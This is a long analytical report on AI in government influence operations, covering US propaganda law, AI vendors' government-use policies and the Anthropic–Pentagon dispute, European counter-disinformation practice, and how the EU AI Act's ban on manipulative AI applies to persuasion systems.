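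Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, who used to advise the Pentagon, told The Intercept that earlier American efforts had worked badly and could embarrass the country when exposed. He expects AI to make such campaigns "stupider, not more effective", partly because planners may get the answers they want from a model about a country they don't understand. He made this forecast in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The newer websites at least reached people, though nobody has shown that they changed any minds. The risk of embarrassment doesn't depend on the quality of the AI, and it may grow if agents publish more than their supervisors can read.

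Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to describing these systems as a mere answer to rivals. She told The Intercept that offensive and defensive uses are "two sides of the same coin" and that the military could use the technology exactly as its adversaries do. The command's list closely resembles what American researchers have reported about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose software reads social media and composes tailored propaganda. Khlaaf's argument doesn't prove that the Pentagon should do without AI, since American restraint probably wouldn't stop GoLaxy. But it does show that responding to a rival isn't enough to make a programme defensive, because each government can cite the other's programme to justify its own.

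### American limits on propaganda at home

Congress has concentrated on protecting Americans from military propaganda. Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, bars the Defense Department from spending money on propaganda within the United States unless a law specifically authorises it. According to RAND, Title 10 also establishes a principal adviser on information operations, whose duties include managing the risk that messages meant for foreigners reach Americans.

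The National Security Act goes further on politics, forbidding covert action intended to influence American political processes, public opinion, policies or media. However, its definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities, and a defence law passed in 2019 counts clandestine military operations in the information environment as traditional military activities. The ban therefore applies more clearly to the CIA than to Special Operations Command, whose limits come mainly from the spending rule and Pentagon policy.

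These rules were easier to follow when the military dropped leaflets or broadcast radio to one region. RAND's full report says it is becoming "increasingly challenging to avoid affecting US persons". BlueShift News, one of the seven websites, publishes in English, and a Spanish speaker in Miami could read Entorno Diario as easily as one in Bogotá. If the command's agents published material for others to cite, a chatbot could also repeat it to an American student with no sign of where it came from.

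Such spillover would not clearly break the law if the planners intended the material for a foreign audience. An American who came across it would struggle to prove otherwise, because the planning documents are often classified. The command could reduce the problem by labelling its material, because an American who knows that a government wrote an article can judge it accordingly. None of these laws requires labels, and they protect foreign readers even less, so those readers depend largely on the Pentagon's own policy on truth and attribution.

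### OpenAI's principles for governments

Since US law leaves foreign persuasion mostly unrestricted, the companies that supply the models could set their own limits. In principles for this kind of work published in July 2026, OpenAI rejects "a categorical distinction between offense and defense", because people may describe the same operation either way depending on its purpose, context and intended effects. The same audience analysis can indeed serve a warning or a deception.

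OpenAI relies instead on who the customer is and on a short list of prohibited uses. It favours governments that are accountable to their people and respect the rule of law, and it says that hard trade-offs, including those over force and privacy, are for those governments to make. The prohibited uses are mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions (including decisions to use force) made without appropriate human judgement, and the evasion of law or oversight.

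Foreign influence operations are not on the list and are hard to fit under any of its headings. A fake news site in Arabic doesn't decide anybody's liberty or legal status, and its readers live outside the government's jurisdiction. The principles also forbid using AI to circumvent elections, but that passage seems to concern the checks on a government's own power rather than another country's vote. OpenAI could still refuse a particular campaign on the grounds that the campaign does not benefit people or strengthen democracy. It expects the principles to become clearer through individual decisions, as common law does. But it promises to share those precedents within the company, so the public may never learn how it ruled on a request for covert propaganda.

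OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that companies should help inform such decisions but not make them alone. A good argument for this is that if OpenAI blocked every lawful operation it disliked, it would be making foreign policy without answering to voters.

The argument is weaker for influence work than for most other uses of AI, because the people affected are foreigners. People who read the campaign's claims that the Sinovac vaccine was fake had no vote on the officials responsible. American voters did, but they knew nothing about the campaign until Reuters exposed it, and democratic accountability can hardly work when voters don't know what officials are doing.

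Oversight bodies with access to secret records could partly fill that gap. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) offers them $5 million in training, technical support and credits, along with trials of tools for examining the records behind AI-assisted decisions. An inspector general could use such tools to check thousands of automated replies instead of three series. The tools would help only if the military kept those records and let inspectors see them.

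The contract could contain stricter terms than the principles, but neither side had published it when The Intercept investigated it in March 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did release a clause under which its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, critics point out that "intentionally" allows wide latitude. One of them, former Army under secretary Brad Carson, co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic. The rules on domestic propaganda have the same weakness because they also depend on what planners intended. Altman's excerpts concern surveillance and force, so they do not show whether the contract restricts influence operations.

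### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

Anthropic forbids ordinary customers to run deceptive campaigns, but it may adapt its restrictions for certain government customers if it considers the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. For example, as of December 2025, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* allowed carefully selected agencies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but kept all other restrictions, expressly including the ban on disinformation campaigns.

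An agency with that exception could have Claude study a Russian propaganda network but not create a fake local journalist to counter it. The exception comes close to separating defensive analysis from offensive persuasion, and does so more clearly than OpenAI's principles. Anthropic also considered how much independent and democratic oversight an agency was under, and limited the exception to models at a lower level of its own safety scale.

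The Pentagon's terms were broader and, by January 2026, also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic then agreed, in negotiations over a new military platform, to remove most of the remaining restrictions, but insisted on keeping those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

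Neither of those would prevent a covert influence campaign abroad. The court's account of the negotiations doesn't list the restrictions Anthropic was willing to drop, so it doesn't establish that the company had given up its ban on disinformation. The talks also collapsed, so the offer shows at most what Anthropic might have accepted.

Anthropic's current policy still allows tailored government contracts but doesn't name any restriction that all of them must include. The ordinary ban on deceptive campaigns still binds an agency without such a contract. Whether it also binds an agency with one depends on terms that outsiders generally cannot read. Anthropic could make this much clearer by stating in the policy itself that no government contract may permit disinformation, as its earlier page did.

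A ban in a contract would still be hard to enforce. The court found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. Anthropic's investigators could not read the Pentagon's prompts as they had read those from the Malaysian platform. They would have to rely on the customer's honesty, a leak, or a researcher like DiResta who noticed the results.

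### May a vendor restrict lawful government use?

The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its two remaining restrictions. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to label the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The government applied the label, and Anthropic sued.

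Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues the government's side for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a vendor creates too much uncertainty when its AI is essential to a mission and it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Commanders do need to know that a tool will work, and voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier added its own conditions, the military might also have to check a dozen companies' rules before it acted.

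Anthropic replied that it did not want to make military decisions. It said its limits came from knowing how its models fail, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" may include things that no legislature has considered. This argument applies at least as well to influence operations, because American propaganda rules do not specifically address an AI agent that can argue with thousands of foreigners at once.

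Two federal courts, applying different laws, have disagreed about the label. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

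In September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had found that Anthropic could not reach Claude once it was running in a national security system. But the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had already blocked some tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In its view, the president and the secretary of war had to balance the competing risks.

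On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the court will probably agree to rehear it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

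Neither ruling requires a company to sell AI without conditions. A vendor can refuse, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. It is still unsettled how severely the government may treat a vendor for refusing. Even if few companies ever faced a heavy penalty, others would probably drop their restrictions to avoid the risk.

A refusal also has limited practical effect. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day his deadline expired. The military could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines. Anthropic's refusal did start a public argument about surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon might otherwise have settled in private. The argument did not extend to deceiving foreign civilians, because neither restriction Anthropic defended covered it.

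Congress or the Pentagon could address this without relying on any vendor. Every MISO programme already has to specify how to attribute its messages, so a rule that messages to civilians must name the US government would fit the existing process. The rule could allow exceptions in active combat and let local writers use pseudonyms for their safety. Planners would lose influence because some audiences would dismiss a signed message, but those audiences would be responding to a relevant fact about the source.

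## Disrupting foreign manipulation: NATO and European practice

European governments usually encounter influence operations as targets, and they describe most of their own work as defence. The European Union calls this threat foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). Its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), defines FIMI as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour that could harm a society's values, procedures or political processes. The behaviour must also be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. A state, a non-state group or a proxy can carry it out.

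Unlike disinformation, FIMI can include true stories if their backers spread them manipulatively, but it is limited to foreign actors. A network of fake local newspapers is FIMI if Moscow runs it, but not if a domestic party does. The EEAS detected 540 incidents in 2025, according to China Observers' *Europe’s Awakening to the FIMI Challenge*, and EEAS (2026) counts more than a hundred countries among that year's targets.

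Counter-FIMI means measures to detect, withstand, answer, disrupt or deter FIMI. Colley (2026) reviews the evidence for these measures in *Counter-FIMI*, a report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia. He argues that governments should be more willing to act against the people who run FIMI campaigns, but acknowledges that little is known about whether this works.

### Five kinds of response

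Colley sorts efforts to counter foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) into monitoring, resilience, communication, cooperation and disruption. Any of the five can shift from informing the public to acting on an adversary or an audience, though only disruption sounds offensive.

Monitoring means finding and tracking campaigns. The EEAS's *Dismantling the Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) house of cards* introduced the FIMI Explorer, a public tool for browsing the networks behind known campaigns. But publishing a list can also penalise the people on it. The EEAS runs EUvsDisinfo, a website that exposes pro-Kremlin disinformation, and in 2018 three Dutch media outlets sued over articles it had labelled. According to *The Ethics of Outsourcing Information Conflict* (Pamment and Ahonen, 2023), EUvsDisinfo removed the articles, the outlets dropped the case,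 and the site eventually stopped listing European outlets. A label from an EU body can damage an outlet even if the EU doesn't intend it to, so the outlet needs a way to contest it.

Researchers have rarely tested whether better monitoring improves responses, because its value seems obvious. The EEAS records campaigns in a standard format inspired by computer security, but Colley doubts that officials can match each tactic with a fixed countermeasure, the way a programmer patches a flaw. Removing an influencer who sympathises with a foreign state might be sensible in one situation and cause partisan outrage in another.

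The evidence is better for resilience, which includes media literacy lessons and "prebunking" (warning people about a false claim or a trick before they meet it). Both can help people recognise disinformation, though few studies cover poorer countries and the programmes are expensive to extend to a whole population. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers wrote a guide to answering likely fears about vaccines in advance. A doctor who uses it with patients is informing them, but a ministry that secretly paid influencers to repeat the same answers as their own opinion would be manipulating its audience. Van Diggelen and colleagues see a risk of manipulation in all such teaching, and conclude that defenders must be completely open about who they are and what they intend.

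Communication covers fact-checks, warning labels and counter-messaging. Fact-checking is the best-studied countermeasure, and on balance it reduces belief in false claims. The effect of counter-campaigns is harder to judge because it can't be inferred from their reach. Counter-campaigns can also become covert operations. In December 2020 Meta removed more than 100 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages that it traced to people associated with the French military. They targeted French-speaking Africa, apparently to counter Russian operations there. Meta removed a similar number of Russian accounts and pages, so the Russian threat was real, but the French network also hid its origins from African readers.

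Cooperation can inform the public and hinder an adversary at the same time. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Britain published intelligence that Russia might stage an attack as a pretext. Bellingcat, an investigative group, analysed public material that supported the warning. A pretext that everyone expects is much less useful, so publishing the warning also hindered Russia. The two governments would have deceived the public if they had asked Bellingcat to present their intelligence as its own discovery. The evidence that cooperation helps comes mainly from case studies and expert testimony, and some officials told researchers that attending too many joint groups slowed them down.

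Disruption is meant to affect the adversary, but some forms also inform the public. A 2024 US indictment revealed that the Russian broadcaster RT had paid an American company, Tenet Media, $10 million through shell companies to make videos with hidden Russian messaging, so viewers learned who had funded them. During the 2018 congressional elections, the United States reportedly knocked the Internet Research Agency offline without informing voters.

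### What disruption achieves

Colley separates tactical disruption, which slows the spread of material, from strategic disruption, which imposes costs on the people who produce it.

| Measure | Immediate effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing accounts and sites of Doppelgänger (Russian) and Spamouflage (Chinese) | Both networks lost many of them | Both kept operating at scale |
| European ban on RT, March 2022 | Visits from search fell by 100%, visits from social media by 70% and worldwide traffic by 18% | RT used mirror sites, similar domain names and other YouTube channels |
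| US prosecution over Tenet Media, 2024 | The company closed and lost a YouTube channel with 316,000 subscribers | Any long-term deterrent effect is unclear |
| US cyberattack on the Internet Research Agency, 2018 | The agency went offline for a short time | It is unclear how much this disrupted, or whether Russia understood the message |

Colley counts the ban on RT as a gain, even though it did not block everything, because RT had to spend time and money getting round it. Sanctions work less well when nobody enforces them. In 2026 EU DisinfoLab reported that the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under sanctions for its part in Doppelgänger, could still use businesses in Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland.

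Deterrence is a more ambitious goal, because the adversary must decide against a campaign it would otherwise have run. A government can try to deter campaigns by making them fail, exposing them or threatening punishment. Colley finds no good evidence that any of these methods has deterred a hostile state. Governments seldom explain why they dropped a plan, and nobody can observe campaigns that did not happen. If fewer campaigns are detected, the operators might have become better at hiding them.

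European policy has moved ahead of this evidence. The EEAS now has a FIMI Deterrence Playbook, which it describes as a way to make FIMI "more costly and less sustainable for perpetrators". The playbook targets the intermediaries, proxies and service providers that campaigns depend on, according to the summary in the Social Science Research Council's *4th EEAS Report on Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference Threats*. That seems sensible, because a hosting company has more to lose from a sanction than an intelligence service does. Colley thinks that individuals and firms may be deterrable, but that a well-funded state will find replacements. He thinks it is more realistic to hope that the state will choose other targets, which would help the country that deterred it but harm the next target.

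### Colley's case against ruling out offence

Many people in this field call themselves the "defender community". Colley traces the habit to computer security, where companies protect their own networks without attacking others'. He argues that this defensive approach has let hostile actors take the initiative and left governments dependent on platforms, which control removals and earn money from the engaging material that foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) imitates. Governments have more control over sanctions, prosecutions and diplomacy. Since anything that makes FIMI harder or riskier can contribute to deterrence, he concludes that governments should ask which combination of these measures is best rather than reject them on principle.

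His conclusion is easiest to accept for measures that governments take in public. A sanction names its target and the government behind it, and a prosecution must also hold up in court. Both can pass the tests of openness and authority, even if they look offensive. The argument is harder to apply to secret measures, and Colley's framework includes "covert disruption" as a possible alternative to naming the culprit. Running fake accounts against a troll farm would deceive readers, while disabling its servers would not.

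Van Diggelen and colleagues go further than Colley, arguing that credible deterrence ultimately means building an offensive capability much like the enemy's. They rate an enemy's use of psychological manipulation as an extreme risk, partly because it targets whole populations without distinguishing soldiers from civilians. They rate a defender's counterattack one level lower, as a high risk, because its purpose is to deter. These ratings were only a first attempt meant to start a discussion, but the difference is hard to defend, because a manipulative message deceives a civilian to the same degree regardless of who sent it or why.

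Colley concedes three main risks, including retaliation and escalation. Retaliation can fall on people who had no part in the decision. In early 2022, Germany's independent media regulator ruled that RT's German channel had no valid broadcasting permit, and Russia responded by closing the Moscow operation of Deutsche Welle, Germany's international public broadcaster. Escalation is a particular danger after a cyberattack, because no one has settled what a proportionate response would be.

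Harm to free speech at home may be the most serious risk. FIMI often copies the arguments of real citizens, so a platform that removes it can easily remove their posts too. Colley warns that rules for restricting online content are "ripe for abuse by illiberal leaders". He compares officials who count deleted posts with American commanders in Vietnam who counted dead enemies as a sign of victory while their operations reduced support for the South Vietnamese government. By that comparison, a government could remove thousands of fake accounts and still lose if its citizens came to see it as a censor.

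### PERSISTENCE and the example of Taiwan

Colley argues, against a common view, that analysts cannot work out the right response from a campaign's content alone. The same false claim of election fraud may be a joke in one country and start mass protests in another. His PERSISTENCE framework therefore lists eleven things to consider: political context, economic costs, regulation, socio-cultural factors, information and evidence, systems and processes, technological capability, exposure and attribution, national strategy, cooperation, and evolution and escalation. Officials answer questions under each heading and can then rate their confidence in a proposed response as high, medium or low.

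Colley does not apply the framework to Taiwan, but his account of Taiwan's response to Chinese campaigns contains enough to try it.

| Factor | Question | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Do we have legal powers that we can enforce? | Laws ban foreign political donations and limit foreign ownership of broadcasters, and the authorities have used them |
| Cooperation | Whose help do we need? | Volunteer fact-checkers, a fact-checking chatbot and media literacy courses support the government's work |
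| Political | How will this affect politics at home? | The opposition KMT, which is friendlier to Beijing, regards US support as foreign interference and calls it hypocritical to act only against China |
| Socio-cultural | How will the public interpret it? | The main parties face accusations of using fake accounts and paid users themselves |
| Evolution and escalation | What happens next? | There is little evidence of deterrence, and the resentment gives China new tensions to exploit |

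An official might reasonably rate regulation and cooperation "high" and the other three lower. Those ratings, unlike a list of legal powers alone, would give the official a reason to apply the rules on fake accounts to Taiwan's own parties before prosecuting more people for links with Beijing.

PERSISTENCE has no rule for weighing a high rating against a low one, so two ministries could fill in the same form and make opposite choices. Colley accepts that the ratings are subjective and wants other people to try the framework and share their results. A bigger gap for telling defence from offence is that it has no question about whether the government's own messages are true or signed. Its questions are about how audiences would react if the action became public, so a deceptive campaign that seemed unlikely to leak could score well.

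### Detection, de-amplification and generated replies

Software can now do much of the work of countering foreign manipulation. The EU has funded tools that help journalists verify images and text, and researchers have proposed an alert system for NATO that would detect hostile campaigns and track them across platforms. Other proposals would use AI to reduce the reach of misleading posts or write factual replies to them. Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, expects AI to make it quicker and easier to attribute campaigns, but reports that the best fact-checking still combines AI with human judgement.

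"Cognitive warfare" is NATO's term for attempts to change how whole populations think and act. In *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*, Lahmann, Custers and Scott (2025) object mainly to systems that governments would run to counter it. A platform moderates posts under a contract with its users, but a government has no such contract with its citizens and needs a legal basis before it interferes.

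The first concern is privacy. A detector needs data on both hostile and ordinary accounts to learn to tell them apart, so it has to process information about many people who have done nothing wrong. Asking everyone for consent would not solve this, because those who refused would be missing from the data, making the detector less reliable.

Freedom of expression sets a stricter limit. Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a state may not ban information merely because it is false. It has to show a threat to a specific interest, such as national security, public health or another person's reputation. The right to receive information also applies "regardless of frontiers", so a message's foreign origin is not enough to justify suppressing it, and Europeans may generally choose to read foreign propaganda.

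Lahmann and colleagues add a people's collective right to govern itself. Citizens who fear that an official system will flag their mistakes may speak only when they are certain, and public debate is one of the main ways people discover that they are wrong.

Lahmann and colleagues argue that detection alone can harm freedom of speech, because once a system labels a post as part of a hostile campaign, officials have an incentive to act on the label and may trust it too readily. The risk depends on who receives the result. A newspaper with a list of suspicious accounts can investigate and publish its findings, but a security ministry with the same list can pressure a platform in private.

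De-amplification means showing a post to fewer people instead of deleting it. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend it because it seems gentler than deletion, and would keep bans for cases of real necessity. In 2018 Facebook claimed that demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false cut engagement with them by 80 percent. De-amplification is milder than deletion only if the platform tells the author, because users can see that a post has been deleted and appeal, but may never find out that it has been demoted.

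Generated replies add speech instead of removing it. Experiments with corrective chatbots suggest that a good reply can work, but the sender still matters. In the Verfassungsblog essay *European Security and the Threat of ‘Cognitive Warfare’* (2024), Lahmann imagines a citizen who opposes the government and gets an automatic phone alert saying that a story about the dangers of a vaccine is false and part of a Russian campaign. The alert could be correct and still convince that person that the government is hiding something. Leaving off the government's name would avoid this reaction but would deceive the recipient.

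### Proving harm and finding the source

A state can lawfully interfere with these rights only if it shows that doing so is necessary, which is difficult if nobody can show what a campaign achieved. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a faked recording appeared to capture the candidate Michal Šimečka discussing election fraud. He lost, and many reports treated the recording as decisive. But Lahmann and colleagues note that only 18 percent of Slovak voters trusted their government and that Russian influence efforts there went back many years. In Romania, the constitutional court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election after intelligence revealed a campaign for a pro-Russian candidate. Widespread anger at the main parties also explained much of his success.

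In experiments published since then, chatbots clearly shifted volunteers' opinions in conversation, which weakens part of this scepticism. The experiments do not show that a particular recording decided an election.

Attribution is also difficult because many false stories start in the target country and foreign operators only pick them up. Lahmann's essay cites the 2023 bedbug panic in Paris, which Russian operatives presumably did not start but exploited once it was spreading. A detector would have to identify when an ordinary rumour became a foreign operation and distinguish worried Parisians from operatives repeating the same story.

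Lahmann and colleagues would still let governments act without proof of harm under the precautionary principle, which EU law applies to dangers that science cannot yet measure. They suggest a law could permit AI-assisted intervention only after a competent authority had declared a crisis that seriously threatened public security or health. They consider the platforms' duties under the EU's Digital Services Act sufficient the rest of the time.

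That last judgement seems optimistic. Colley cites tests by the NATO centre in which platforms still failed to find and remove inauthentic content under that law. A campaign in the final days before a vote might also be over before anyone declared a crisis. Yet a looser rule would let a government use the system whenever it disliked a story, and the officials who declare the crisis may be standing for re-election. Requiring a court to confirm the declaration within days would reduce that danger.

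### Human control of automated replies

Van Diggelen works at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and his three co-authors work for Australia's defence science agency. They compare AI in information operations with autonomous weapons, because both can remove people from decisions about others' lives and freedoms. They expect defenders to need AI to keep up, and argue that leaving hostile campaigns unanswered could be worse than running a risky defence. But they reject full automation. If a machine wrongly silences a whistleblower, it may be unclear who is responsible. People may also resent a machine's judgement more than a person's. The researchers add that AI reasons too rigidly about context. That objection has weakened since 2025 as models have improved, but better models do not settle who is responsible for a mistake.

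The usual remedy is to have a person approve each decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues think this can fail because the system has already chosen which posts to examine and what to recommend, and a busy reviewer may accept its advice without thinking. They want the system to explain its advice in a way that makes the reviewer think critically, instead of arguing that the advice is right.

Real review also takes people. Suppose a government wants to send 10,000 replies a day and a reviewer needs one minute for each:

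10,000 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

A government could afford that, though one minute is hardly enough to check a disputed claim. It would be cheaper to let the system send approved answers to simple questions, such as when polling stations close, and pass anything disputed to a person. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a similar partnership, in which people sometimes study a case closely and sometimes delegate. Officials could then justify each approved answer in public, which they could not do for thousands of improvised ones.

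It also matters who is in control. The researchers suggest the users themselves, the leaders of online communities, or a government body that openly represents elected leaders. They insist that whoever it is must be accepted by the people affected. On a forum such as r/ChangeMyView, that would mean asking the moderators before any official bot replied to a member.

### What governments owe the groups they fund

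Governments leave much of the daily work of countering disinformation to charities, researchers and volunteers. Pamment and Ahonen explain that this is cheaper and that an independent group is often more credible. In a dispute about vaccines, for example, people are more likely to believe a doctor than a minister. The arrangement also exposes small organisations to hostile states.

The Institute for Statecraft, a Scottish charity, used more than £2 million from the British government to run the Integrity Initiative, a network against Russian disinformation. In 2018 hackers with probable links to the Russian state stole and published its documents. Russian media presented the network as a conspiracy of intelligence officers. In Britain the scandal centred on a few of the charity's political tweets, including one that shared a story calling Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, a "useful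 idiot" for the Kremlin.

When a cyberattack took EU DisinfoLab's website offline in 2020, the group said that only Americans came to its aid and that no organisation based in the EU did. Pamment and Ahonen argue that a charity can manage many of the risks of its work but cannot be expected to face a foreign intelligence service alone. They recommend that, before signing a contract, a government and the group it funds agree who will watch for threats, who will pay to investigate a cyberattack, and when the government will help with a lawsuit or a harassment campaign. Groups whose work is likely to provoke retaliation should get more help, including from intelligence analysts who know the adversary. In their view, governments remain responsible for work they outsource and should not keep a programme "deniable" so that they can disown it when something goes wrong.

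State funding may affect which claims a group checks, but it does not make the group's findings false, and anyone can compare them with the evidence. If a foreign ministry pays for a project that exposes only Russian falsehoods, every article may be accurate while the ministry's own falsehoods go unexamined. Such a group can fairly claim to have exposed a lie, but not to be a neutral judge of who lies.

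Disclosure matters even more when the work involves arguing with people directly. In Lithuania, 5,000 volunteers known as the Elves dispute the claims of pro-Kremlin trolls online, and the government funds them through a non-governmental organisation. Someone who meets an Elf in a comment thread is talking to a real citizen who is expressing their own opinions, but may not know that public money supports the network. Russian broadcasters would have a motive to publicise that funding.

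StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking group, follows an international code of principles and pays for its fact-checking with commercial work such as training, although a grant from an American institute covers its foreign-language sites. Its editor says that attempts to scare off its partners no longer work because it does not depend on donors. Few groups can fund themselves this way. For the rest, Pamment and Ahonen suggest asking how well a group's mandate would hold up if its agreement with the government leaked. A group that has already published its funding, its instructions and its right to choose its own subjects has much less to fear from a leak.

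## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act makes some manipulation with AI illegal. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban goes further than disclosure, which is usually voluntary, as when a government and a charity agree to publish their contract.

Two parts of Article 5 matter most for influence work. Point (a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Point (b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system also distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the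 Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which mainly simplifies and delays the Act's rules. A comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to points (a) and (b). From 2 December 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

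The most detailed explanation of Article 5 is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which draws heavily on consumer law. The Commission published it two days after the bans began to apply, before any court could have interpreted them. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

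### What a regulator has to show

The Commission divides each ban into four conditions, all of which must hold. A plausible causal link must also connect the technique or exploitation, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

The ban applies only if someone puts an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. The Act also applies to operators abroad if the system's output is used in the EU. Because the ban covers sellers, a firm that offered European customers something like the Malaysian platform, with its thousand fake accounts, could break the law before any customer published a post.

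Point (a) then requires one of three kinds of technique. Subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly for viewers to notice, work below conscious awareness. Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. They can count even when people notice them but can't resist, so guilt trips don't pose the difficulty for the law that they pose for the philosophers. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. No human has to intend the manipulation, because a system may learn it in training.

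Chatbots also make false claims by accident. The Commission would not usually call this deceptive if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if nobody uses the system in a sensitive field such as health or elections, so a political campaign could hardly rely on that defence. Almost 30 percent of the claims made by Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion-optimised model were inaccurate, and a developer who trained a model that way for an election would struggle to call the errors incidental.

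The next condition is material distortion, which means the technique must substantially reduce people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A regulator doesn't have to prove that this has already happened. As in consumer law, it can assess whether the technique is likely to have this effect on an average member of the targeted group, or on a particular individual if the messages are highly personal. The European Commission also cites a court ruling that accurate information can mislead through its presentation. The ruling would help regulators act against a chatbot that arranges true claims to suggest a false conclusion.

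Finally, the harm must be significant. The main types are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Regulators consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be undone.

Point (b) requires that the system exploit a vulnerability, not that it use a particular technique. The system doesn't have to reduce anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the Commission assumes that the vulnerability has already done so. An honest, signed message can therefore violate point (b). But only some situations are protected. Extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority count, and temporary unemployment, heavy debt or migration status may count. Loneliness and grievances do not, since anyone can experience them. Many influence operations exploit grievances, so investigators would have to assess those operations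 under point (a).

### How the Commission separates persuasion from manipulation

The Commission says that manipulation usually relies on covert techniques and exploits weaknesses, while lawful persuasion is transparent and gives people relevant, accurate information. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason. These criteria come close to the tests of openness, method and truth. The Commission also considers consent and compliance with other laws, which resemble the authority test. For example, a language course may use subliminal techniques if learners know about them and freely agree.

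One of the Commission's distinctions between manipulation and persuasion fits politics badly. The Commission writes that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the target's expense, while persuasion aligns the interests of both sides. But a candidate can win office with sound arguments, and those arguments aren't manipulative just because some of the voters they persuaded later find that the candidate's policies cost them money.

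The harm condition matters more than any of these distinctions. In another of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban does not apply, because temporary discomfort is not significant harm and the long-term benefits outweigh it. By the same reasoning, Article 5 would not prohibit a health ministry from inventing patients who praise a safe vaccine, although other laws might. These personas would completely fail the openness test. Article 5 therefore distinguishes harmful from harmless manipulation, not defensive analysis from offensive persuasion.

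### Three systems under Article 5

The table applies the conditions to two systems that disclose who runs them and one that does not.

| Condition | Fact-checking chatbot | Campaign chatbot that exploits debt worries | Covert persona network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned technique or protected vulnerability | No, if it is accurate and open about its aim | Probably, if it targets people because they are heavily in debt | Yes, if it deceives people about who is speaking |
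| Material distortion | Unlikely | Plausible, but hard to separate from ordinary campaigning | Easier to show if the operators' instructions survive |
| Significant harm | Unlikely, except after a dangerous error | Possible if people lose money, doubtful if they only change their vote | Possible if posts lead to violence, doubtful if they only change votes |

The fact-checking chatbot is the easiest case. It tells people that it is an AI, names the organisation behind it and links to its evidence. It could still cause harm, for instance by labelling an accurate warning about a contaminated medicine as false. The organisation's legal position would then depend largely on the precautions it had taken.

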